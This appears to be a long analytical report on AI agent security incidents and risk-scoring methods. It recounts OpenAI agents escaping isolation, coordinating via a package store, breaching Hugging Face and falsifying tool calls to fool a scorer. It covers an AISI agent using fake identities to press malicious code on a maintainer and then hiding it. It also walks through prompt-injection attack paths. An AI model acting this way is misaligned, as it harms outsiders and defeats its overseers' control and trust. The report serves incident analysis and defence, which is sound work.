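People at OpenAI had seen parts of this path earlier. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy use by agents took the store offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it.

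OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed a shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

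OpenAI now monitors the models' written reasoning more widely and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In June, the responders had an alert and let the run continue.

### Isolation and communication

OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but left them a service that could connect to it. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face without some route out, so removing every such route is the change most likely to have prevented this harm.

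The agents' isolation from one another also failed at the package store. Someone who had rated "no internet access" and "no contact between agents" as two separate safeguards would have missed that both depended on the package store. OpenAI's remedies include separate network controls at two levels, so that if one fails, the other remains in place.

The agents do not seem to have needed to communicate to escape. In OpenAI's timeline, the first successful internet connection came just after midnight on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first confirmed message in the rebuilt store. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier message board and internet route were available, so earlier contact between agents may have influenced what these agents tried.

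Communication between agents mattered more for the scale of the attack than for finding the method. One agent found the exposed credentials on 10 July and, about 19 hours later, the first way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, so a lone agent might have got that far. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after another agent repeated the method and posted it on their shared board. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours beforehand and found that more than 90 per cent joined the attack.

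METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the others could use. But METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period METR studied, the agents never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the test's scoring system.

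Neither investigation measured the effect of communication. To do that, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared place to write, inside a network with no outside connection.

### Capability and motive

The agents needed considerable skill to carry out the attack, because they found and exploited vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, but copying a method took less skill. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated another agent's attack on a Hugging Face server, though the server blocked its attempts to go further. Once a capable agent has shared a method, less capable agents may be able to use it, so an assessor should not judge a group by its average member.

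The 95 to 5 split between the two models does not show how dangerous each one is, because that would require knowing how many agents were launched on each, and OpenAI withheld some of the figures on scale. The research model also differed from GPT-5.6 Sol in its training for persistence and collaboration, so even a clear difference in rates could not be attributed to skill alone.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the agents' ability alone was not enough to cause the attack. Because the experiments changed the software and instructions together, they cannot show which one helped.

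The sources disagree about the agents' motive, which investigators have to infer from the agents' written reasoning and actions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked.

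METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they already had the answers. They had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their effort went into getting around this check, but OpenAI had not switched it on, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Some may still have been looking for solutions, particularly early on.

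The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Keeping solutions off any site the agents could reach would reduce the incentive if they were looking for solutions, but would do little if they were trying to understand the scorer. In that case, fixing the impossible tasks would help more.

In OpenAI's data, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. Agents may also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed, so the figure may reflect working time as well as difficulty. Some model had solved the other 7 per cent of the tasks discussed, so participation was not limited to agents with impossible tasks.

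Motive and communication also affected each other. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined partly to help the other agents, so many took up an aim they had encountered on the board. Testing each agent alone would have shown how it responded to an impossible task, but not to hundreds of other agents asking for help.

METR's account of the agents' reasoning is less certain than its account of the attack's size. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. It found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, agreed with METR on the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cuts noted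 in the text.

Agents also falsified some tool calls in at least 96 of the records, apparently to test ways of deceiving the automated scorer. All the cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later in July, agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acted against outsiders, this time using open internet access that AISI had given them, mainly so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

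In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent had started with a difficult task, reached the open internet and then a public code-hosting site, and finally tried to influence the maintainer's judgement. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

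Human approval worked here, although it failed more consistently than any other safeguard in Microsoft's exercises. One likely reason is that the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's code and had no reason to trust the sender, whereas the office user sees requests from an assistant she relies on every day. Still, AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

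Tighter control of the internet connection would probably have stopped the agent earlier. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because the agent misused GitHub, which is also a common source of tools. The connection would have had to let agents download from GitHub but block them from posting to it.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team ended all the runs within an hour. The test had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the agents.

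### Why the cause remains unclear

AISI did not vary either setting during its evaluation, so the runs cover only one of the four combinations needed to test the settings' effects.

| | Classifiers on | Classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Internet off | No runs | No runs |
| Internet on | No runs | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) |

With both the internet and the classifiers on, the rate could have been anywhere from zero, if the classifiers had blocked every one of these actions, to 8.2 per cent, if they had blocked none. The result therefore does not show how much the classifiers would have helped.

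The agents needed internet access to contact a maintainer, but access alone was not enough, since it was also on in the 112 runs without any unsanctioned action. Switching it off might also have changed the agents' behaviour. The agents at OpenAI had no direct access and found a way around the restriction. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox, perhaps because they had no need to. If the actions required both open access and the absence of classifiers, dividing the blame between the two would be as arbitrary as it is for the lethal trifecta.

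The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's longer technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so that error cannot explain every case.

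The runs used seven different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 11 to 35 per cent.

However, the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The difference between models is worth investigating, but the counts overstate the number of separate events.

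A follow-up test could use a simulated internet, so that no real person received the agents' messages, and run some agents with classifiers and others without. If the true rate were 20 per cent without classifiers and 10 per cent with them, AISI would need about 200 independent runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to delete everything an agent left behind before starting the next run.

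AISI could not be sure when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they took the outside world to be part of the exercise. If the agents thought the maintainer was fictional, they might behave differently in ordinary use, but the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way.

### Selection and missing denominators

These cases became known in different ways. Microsoft chose which of its red team's findings to publish. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later. AISI found its incident because one agent used a network that triggered an alarm. An attack that nobody noticed, whether it failed or succeeded, would be missing from this section.

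Public records can overstate the share of incidents that involve several threat surfaces if these incidents do more damage and companies are therefore more likely to notice and disclose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies suffer 100 incidents involving one surface and 20 involving several. If they notice and disclose 5 per cent of the first group and half of the second, the public record will contain five single-surface incidents and ten combined ones. Combined failures would then make up two-thirds of known incidents but only a sixth of all incidents.

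The bias could also go in the opposite direction, with incident records undercounting combined failures. When a false note causes a leak weeks after the email that planted it, investigators may record only the leak and so count a combined failure as a simple one.

Most counts of incidents also lack a denominator, the number of times an incident could have happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as faking results, leaving a test environment or working against what the user wanted. Forty-four cases would be alarming in a thousand runs, but much less so in a billion. Microsoft notes that more than 1,800 exposed installations of the agent software OpenClaw leaked access credentials within a week of its release. Readers cannot tell from this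 figure what share of installations leaked, or how many of the leaks led to an attack.

In the Hugging Face case, the proportion of agents on the message board can only be estimated. The 1,200 agents there were 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 and 2 per cent if it launched 60,000. AISI's total is exactly 122 runs, and its reviewers checked all of them, including those that had not raised an alarm. But neither rate applies directly to the office assistant, which has a different task, normally runs with its safeguards on and works for someone who would notice if it spent three days on one request.

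Near misses could provide better evidence because they are more common than disasters and show which safeguards held. OpenAI's logs contained several from May and June, but the details became public only after the agents had broken into another company. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. AISI is now checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

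Which condition seems most important after an incident also depends on when the investigation stops. On 6 July, an investigator could reasonably have concluded that the agents' misuse of the package store depended on the shared credential and the routes OpenAI had just blocked. Two days later, agents were using the store to reach the internet without that credential or those routes. Removing a condition prevents a harm only if every path to that harm depends on it, and one incident shows only the paths the agents took.

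## Risk scores and tiers for agents

Risk scores are meant to help a company decide quickly which of its agents to examine first. Reconstructing a single incident can take investigators weeks, so a company that runs 200 agents cannot study each one that closely. To produce a score, an assessor rates an agent on several dimensions, such as its autonomy and its access to data, and a formula combines the ratings into one number or a tier such as "high risk". The formula largely determines how much the result reveals about combined risk.

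### How AIVSS works

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores one vulnerability at a time in a particular agent. Ken Huang, who also wrote MAESTRO, is one of its leaders and announced version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The starting point for scoring agent risk is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. An assessor answers 11 questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much the attack damages the system and others connected to it. A calculator then looks up the score that experts have assigned to the group of similar answers.

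The assessor then rates the agent on ten "amplification factors", scoring each 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The table paraphrases OWASP's criteria for a full score and applies them to the office assistant.

| Factor | What earns a full score | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's sign-off | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
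| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from ordinary-language instructions | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot in behaviour, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Switches roles or permissions freely while running | 0.5 |
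| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Alters its own tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | 0 |

The factors add up to F = 7. Two multipliers complete the calculation. The threat multiplier T is 1 if attackers already exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor M is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. If B is the CVSS base score, the formulas are

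AARS = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + AARS) × M.

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount that the agent's characteristics add to the base score. Suppose the office assistant's weakness to malicious email has a base score of 6.0, and both multipliers are 1. The AARS is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, and the final score is 8.8. That score is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9). Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical.

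An extra half point on any factor would raise the score to 9.0 and make the finding Critical. An assessor could easily add that much, because OWASP's examples don't always match its criteria. Under the criteria, an agent gets a full score for self-modification only if it changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code. But in an example about a poisoned database, OWASP gives the agent a full score because it modifies its own knowledge base. An assessor who followed that example could give the office assistant, which writes its own notes, a 1 instead of a 0, which would raise the finding's score to 9.2.

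### The change from averaging

The earlier version 0.5 used a different formula. OWASP took the sum of the ten factors as the AARS, averaged it with the CVSS score and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2) × T.

OWASP defended the equal weighting as transparent and balanced, but it could make a severe flaw look mild if the agent had few risky characteristics. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 would get 5.7, even if attackers were already exploiting it. The new formula gives the same flaw 9.5. It treats the CVSS score as a floor, although the mitigation factor can still take the final score below it.

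With the office assistant's inputs, the old formula gives 6.5 (Medium) and the new one gives 8.8 (High). If a team also applied the extra half point, its rating could be two bands higher than under version 0.5, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The difference would come from the new formula and the single judgement to add the half point.

The new formula also bunches scores near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten examples, one for each of its core risks, have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High, which gives a team little help in deciding which of the ten to fix first. A company's ordinary findings might spread out more, because these examples illustrate serious risks.

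### Why the formula misses combinations

OWASP calls agents' capabilities "force multipliers", but the formula adds them. Raising any factor from 0 to 1 increases the final score by

(10 − B) × T × M ÷ 10,

which is 0.4 for the office assistant, whatever the other nine factors are. Take language and persistence, which let a stranger's email become a lasting instruction. The score is 8.8 with both, 8.4 with either one alone and 8.0 with neither. The interaction is therefore

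8.8 − 8.4 − 8.4 + 8.0 = 0.

The same calculation gives zero for every pair of factors in every agent, before rounding. OWASP also publishes a matrix showing which factors matter most for each risk. For tool misuse, these include autonomy, tools and language. An assessor can use the matrix to choose a remedy, but the formula weights all ten factors equally for every risk.

The factors raise the scores of mild flaws more than those of severe ones, whereas a multiplier would do the opposite. The uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10, so a full factor adds 0.4 to a base score of 6.0 but only 0.06 to a base score of 9.4.

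In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that restricting the agent would help more than patching the flaw, which is sensible advice when no patch is complete, as with prompt injection. But if a patch removed the flaw completely and the assessor entered a base score of 0, the formula would still give 6.3. That score is misleading because the harm needs both a flaw and an agent that can act on it, while the formula treats one as a partial substitute for the other.

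For the same reason, the score does not reflect risks that depend on several conditions occurring together, such as the lethal trifecta. Suppose the employer removes every tool the office assistant could use to send or change anything. The tools factor falls from 0.5 to 0, but the score falls only from 8.8 to 8.6, even though private files can no longer leave by email. A careful assessor would notice this and lower the base score too, or delete the finding, but the formula would then only record the assessor's own analysis of how the conditions combine.

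Assessors can enter some of this knowledge in one part of CVSS version 4.0, the separate rating for damage to connected systems. OWASP tells them to consider everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. This can capture how far a compromise might spread, but it can also count the same spread twice, once in the base score and again in the multi-agent factor.

A related weakness is that the mitigation factor can't go below 0.67, so even strong safeguards could lower the office assistant's 8.8 only to 5.9. OWASP reasons that no safeguard can remove all the risk that agents add, and it calls 0.67 provisional until it has data from users. But a safeguard can eliminate a particular attack by removing a condition the attack needs. The factor also doesn't account for findings that rely on the same safeguard, so several can each get the full reduction for one filter.

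### Scores that only rank

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

The advice is sound, but it also applies to the formula's inputs. "Absent", "partial" and "full" are ordered labels, and the formula adds the numbers assigned to them. The office assistant has five full ratings and four partial ones. If OWASP had set a partial rating at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the assistant would score 8.5. At 0.7, it would score 9.1 and be rated Critical. Both values keep the labels in the same order, and the assistant's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

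Bands reduce the false precision of scores, but they exaggerate small differences near a boundary. OWASP puts 6.8 and 7.2 in different bands, but 7.2 and 8.8 in the same one. A company should review any finding within a few tenths of a boundary before using its band to decide what to do next.

### AURA's weighted average

AIVSS scores vulnerabilities, whereas Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score actions, such as submitting a form. A person or a language model rates the action from 0 to 1 on each risk dimension in each relevant context. The overall "gamma score" is

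γ = Σ u(d) × Σ p(c|d) × s(c,d),

where s(c,d) is the rating for dimension d in context c, p(c|d) is the weight of that context within the dimension and u(d) is the weight of the dimension. Dividing γ by the total of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts it on a scale from 0 to 100. In a sample policy, the agent goes ahead below 30, applies safeguards from 30 to 60 and refers the action to a person above that.

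The gamma score is a weighted average, so low ratings can offset high ones. Suppose AURA rates an action on three equally weighted dimensions: use of private data, contact with outsiders and spending. Emailing a private file to a stranger might get 0.8, 0.8 and 0, which gives a gamma score of 53, only a medium risk.

Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate part of this problem. They also calculate a concentration score, 200 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The score runs from 0 to 100. The email to the stranger has a concentration of about 75, while an action rated 0.53 on all three dimensions has the same gamma score but a concentration of zero. The assessor can therefore see when a few dimensions account for the risk.

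Concentration does not show whether the risks in those dimensions make each other worse. An internal payment that uses private data might get 0.8 for private data, 0 for outside contact and 0.8 for spending. It would have the same gamma score and concentration as the email, but only the email sends private data to an outsider. AURA can also chart which ratings rise and fall together across actions. That would show which risks often coincide, but not whether they make each other worse.

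The choice of weights can also hide a specific danger. One suggested scheme gives 50 per cent of the weight to universal dimensions, 40 per cent to industry dimensions and 10 per cent to dimensions specific to the action. If the only hazard is specific to the action, even the maximum rating produces a gamma score of 10, and the sample policy lets the agent proceed. The concentration would be 60, which Satta Chiris and Mishra say should prompt a targeted review, so a company using both measures has to decide which takes precedence.

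AURA handles combinations best through user-written rules that combine conditions and are separate from its score. For example, a company could block any action that sends private data to an outsider during a session that contains untrusted content. This rule would directly represent the lethal trifecta. However, someone has to know about a combination to write a rule for it, and a rule limited to one session would have the same gap as Meta's Rule of Two.

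The sample case is a web agent trying to create an account. It gets a score of 58, so it pauses to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity. The high-risk threshold is two points higher. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite research showing that language models can respond differently to statements with the same meaning, so an automated rating could plausibly vary by that much. They list fewer unintended registrations among the benefits but give no measurements.

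### ARC's highest rating

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, wanted to prevent low ratings from offsetting high ones. Assessors rate an agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions:

- what it may do: autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act and its control over other agents
- how far it reaches: the systems it can use, the number of people it could harm and the paths by which data can leave
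- what it handles and keeps: the sensitivity of its data, its memory and the risk from accumulating information
- how harm develops: whether its actions feed into one another and whether anyone can undo them

An agent is in the high-risk tier if any of its ratings is a 3 or if it has full autonomy on a separate five-level scale. Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a typical tool-using agent that has nine ratings of 2, one of 1 and two of 3. Its average is only 2.08, but it is high-risk because it gets a 3 for reaching outside systems and another for having external paths by which data can leave.

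The average does not affect this result or any other. An agent is low-risk if all its ratings are 1 and the average is below 1.5, but the average of such ratings is always 1. It is medium-risk if the highest rating is 2 or the average is at least 1.5, but the average cannot reach 1.5 unless some rating is above 1. Under these rules, only the highest rating and the autonomy level separate low from medium risk, although Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps.

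Taking the maximum is a reasonable way to flag an agent for attention, because an average can hide one high score. In the paper's illustration, a decision-support system that advises doctors averages only 1.42 but lands in the high tier because it handles regulated data.

The maximum rating is less useful for judging a defence. The office assistant would get a 3 for long-term memory and another 3 for sending data outside the company. If the employer restricted its mail to colleagues, the second rating would fall to 2 or below and the stranger would no longer receive the private file, but the assistant would stay in the high tier because of its memory. Two medium-risk agents remain medium-risk when a company connects them, because a group takes the tier of its highest-rated member. The tier therefore does not reflect the combined capabilities that Spera describes. Liu and colleagues plan to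 extend the framework to multi-agent systems.

A rule based on one rating also depends heavily on getting that rating right. The framework rates authority to act as 3 if an agent can carry out full transactions. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, yet the illustrative transaction agent gets a 1, the rating for read-only or advisory agents. Changing that rating to 3 would move the agent from the medium tier to the high tier.

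### Choosing an aggregation rule

Two invented profiles show how much the rule matters. Each has three ratings from 0 to 3.

| Rule | Profile (3, 3, 0) | Profile (2, 2, 2) | Rated riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Average | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | (3, 3, 0) |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Product | 0 | 8 | (2, 2, 2) |

If the ratings describe the three conditions of the lethal trifecta, with external communication last, the product ranks the profiles correctly. The first assistant can read everything but cannot send anything, so it cannot leak the data in this way, while the second has moderate amounts of all three and can. If the ratings instead describe how easily an attacker could get in through email, shared documents and tools, the product is misleading. An attacker could easily get into the first assistant through email or shared documents, but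 its product would be zero because the tools rating is zero.

The right rule for combining scores depends on whether an attack needs all the conditions or only one of them. The assessor has to know this beforehand, because the scores don't show it. They could then use the product or minimum for conditions that a single attack needs together, and the maximum or a sum to compare separate attacks. AIVSS, AURA and ARC each apply one rule to a mixture of both kinds of condition.

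The product of ordinal ratings also depends on which numbers label the levels. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the profiles (4, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 3) have products of 16 and 27. If the levels are relabelled 1, 2, 4 and 8, the profiles become (8, 8, 1) and (4, 4, 4), and both products are 64. The maximum and minimum depend only on the order of the levels, so this relabelling cannot change how they rank profiles, but they do assume that a 3 on one dimension is comparable to a 3 on another.

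Assessors' mistakes also affect the rules' results differently. Suppose an agent should not be rated 3 on any of ARC's twelve dimensions, but each rating has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a mistaken 3. There is a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one mistake puts the agent in the high tier. One such mistake would usually change an average only slightly. A company choosing between the rules therefore has to weigh false alarms against hidden dangers.

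### Official guidance

In 2012, NIST gave general advice to analyse vulnerabilities together, and a company could apply that advice to an agent. AIVSS would not provide this combined analysis, since each score covers one vulnerability.

OWASP links AIVSS to a newer NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AIVSS scores are meant to contribute to "measure" and to inform decisions under "manage". Two NIST employees sit on the AIVSS review board. A company can use the link to see where a score fits into its process, but the link is not evidence that NIST has tested the formula.

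OWASP says that when a system changes, assessors should consider "interaction effects" that they could not see by evaluating the components separately. The scoring procedure has no step for assessing these effects and no field for recording them.

Liu and colleagues report that the US Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that follows the guidance for its credit models would therefore need another method for agents.

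### The case for scores

The best defence of scores is that they are quick to produce and make assessors' reasoning visible. A team that knows a system well can rate ten factors in minutes, and a colleague who disagrees can point to the specific rating they dispute. OWASP chose a three-point scale to make assessments repeatable. A common format also lets companies compare findings from different teams and record them in the same register.

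In version 0.8, OWASP suggests that a committee use risk scores alongside its own judgement to sort agents into high, moderate and low risk tiers, with more testing for higher tiers. The committee could also consider which findings an attacker could use together, since the scoring formula leaves this out.

This two-stage approach works if the first stage does not discard dangerous combinations. Suppose a company examines only findings that score 7.0 or more. An injection weakness at 6.5 and a memory weakness at 6.0 would both fall below that threshold, and nobody would check whether one leads to the other. The company could reduce this danger by selecting whole agents for closer study, including any agent that meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, whatever its scores.

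### Do assessors agree?

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, tests whether AIVSS scores depend on who assigns them. One assessor first scored a set of threats. Eight people from universities and industry then worked through two practice examples and rated threats from the same set, without calculating the scores themselves. Pairs of raters' ratings fell in the same severity band 92.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 84.6 to 98.0), and 111 of the 120 ratings matched the first assessor's band.

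That is encouraging, but exact agreement doesn't correct for chance, so the study also uses two statistics that do. If 90 per cent of threats fell into one band and the rest into another, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 82 per cent of the time. Raters can also reach the same band from different ratings, because a higher score on one factor cancels a lower score on another. Everyone rated threats that someone else had already identified and described, so the test doesn't show whether two teams examining the same agent would find the same threats.

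Judging safeguards seems to be harder. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60 per cent and to within one level on 96.7 per cent. Two people choosing among four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5 per cent of the time, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large disagreements.

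The assessors disagreed most often when documents described a control but nothing proved that the system enforced it. Such disagreements can also change an AIVSS score. The office assistant scores 7.3 (High) if an assessor considers its safeguards partial, and 5.9 (Medium) if the assessor considers them strong.

Agent benchmarks have a similar problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

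### Do scores predict harm?

Assessors can agree on a rating that is wrong. *AgentStripes* (2026) describes a model for rating the maturity of an agent's safeguards and sets out four claims that such a rating needs to justify. The rating must reflect the evidence, other assessors must reach the same result, a low level must mean weak safeguards and not just missing documents, and the level must support the decisions people base on it. The paper offers evidence for parts of the first two claims and leaves the testing of its hypotheses to a later study.

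OWASP's evidence for AIVSS also comes mostly from expert opinion. In December 2025, it surveyed contributors to the project on the severity of the ten core risks. They ranked access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. In the worked examples, access control violations score 9.7, but goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten (7.1). The comparison is rough because the survey covered whole categories, while each example covers one scenario, and the goal manipulation scenario is mild. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", although the respondents had helped develop the system.

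Older scoring systems give reason for caution about scoring agents. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other ways of prioritising software flaws and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The choice of system can therefore determine which flaw a company fixes first. The disagreement does not show which system is wrong, because they partly measure different things, such as severity and the likelihood of exploitation.

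One of the three, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, uses decision trees instead of a sum, and OWASP is developing a version for assessing agents alongside AIVSS. A decision tree can represent interaction between factors because the effect of one answer can depend on earlier answers. For example, a tree could include a question about outgoing email only for assistants that read both untrusted content and private files, and mark those that can also send email for urgent review.

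The AIVSS, AURA and ARC publications do not report whether agents with higher scores later suffer more successful attacks. A company with enough agents could find out by scoring copies of them, attacking the copies in a test environment and comparing the scores with the results. It could then check whether adding one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, improves the predictions. If it does, the merged score leaves out information about how the agent's weaknesses combine.

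## Attack graphs and probabilistic risk models

Like Dehghantanha's causal threat graph, an attack graph records what each step of an attack requires and what it makes possible next. A probabilistic model adds the chance that each step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. Both can represent how weaknesses depend on each other, which a single score leaves out, but they require more information from the analyst.

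### Nodes, preconditions and paths

In a state graph, one kind of attack graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment, and each arrow is an attacker's action that changes it. State graphs grow quickly, and just ten true-or-false conditions can produce up to 1,024 states. An attribute graph has one node for each condition, so the same ten conditions need only ten nodes. Arrows run from the conditions an attack step requires to the step, and from the step to its result.

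The preconditions for a stranger to control the office assistant's session are that the stranger can send it email and that its model obeys instructions in email. That control is in turn a precondition for the leak, along with the assistant's ability to open private files and to email outsiders. A path is a series of such steps from something the attacker can already do to the final harm. Removing any one of these preconditions removes this path, as with the lethal trifecta, but a second path through memory might remain.

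### ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates attribute graphs for applications made up of several agents. The tool extends MulVAL, an older program that analyses ordinary computer networks. The analyst enters facts about the application, such as which agent takes the user's request, which agents pass data to each other and which can reach the internet. The analyst also enters the known weaknesses of each language model and any missing safeguards.

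Rules then define what can be derived from the facts. Under one rule, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, its model has a particular known weakness, and nothing sanitizes the input. Under another, an agent that can reach the internet is vulnerable to "excessive agency" if the agent before it is vulnerable to prompt injection and its own model has a suitable weakness. The program applies the rules until it can derive nothing new, and the chain of derivations is the attack graph.

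No standard register of language model weaknesses existed, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. It had 44 records covering 37 model versions. They took the records from three papers and their own attacks, and included the attack success rate where possible.

They tried the tool on two applications whose agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The first, a trip planner, has three agents that run in sequence. An attacker adds a line to the user's request telling the planner to prefer a certain travel blog. The research agent visits the blog, which contains hidden text recommending a "restaurant" at a location the attacker chose, and the last agent puts that location in the itinerary. The graph shows one path, in which each agent's failure is a precondition for the next.

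The second application answers email and resembles the office assistant. An attacker sends a message that threatens the agent with termination and tells it to include its instructions in its output. The agent that sorts the mail complies, and the agent that drafts replies sends the instructions back to the attacker. The attacker uses them to write a second email, which asks for the subject, sender and first 50 characters of any recent message marked "Sensitive" or "Confidential". The drafting agent searches the mailbox and replies with the results. In the graph, leaked instructions are a precondition for leaked data, which fits Microsoft's finding that many of the most damaging attacks began with an agent revealing how it worked.

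Gandhi and colleagues say ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. This shows that the rules can express such attacks, but it is weak evidence that the tool would find new ones, because the same team designed the attacks and wrote the rules for them. A stronger test would be to generate a graph for an unfamiliar application, let other people attack that application and count how many of their successful attacks were in the graph.

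### How ATAG ranks paths

ATAG ranks paths by score. It scores each step by multiplying the scores of its preconditions, which use attack success rates where they apply, by a score for the rule itself. If several steps lead to the same result, it keeps only the highest score. A path's score is the score of its final goal.

ATAG keeps only the highest score, which is sensible for finding the worst single path but understates the chance of the harm. If three independent entry points each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to the harm, ATAG's method would give 5 per cent instead of 14.3 per cent.

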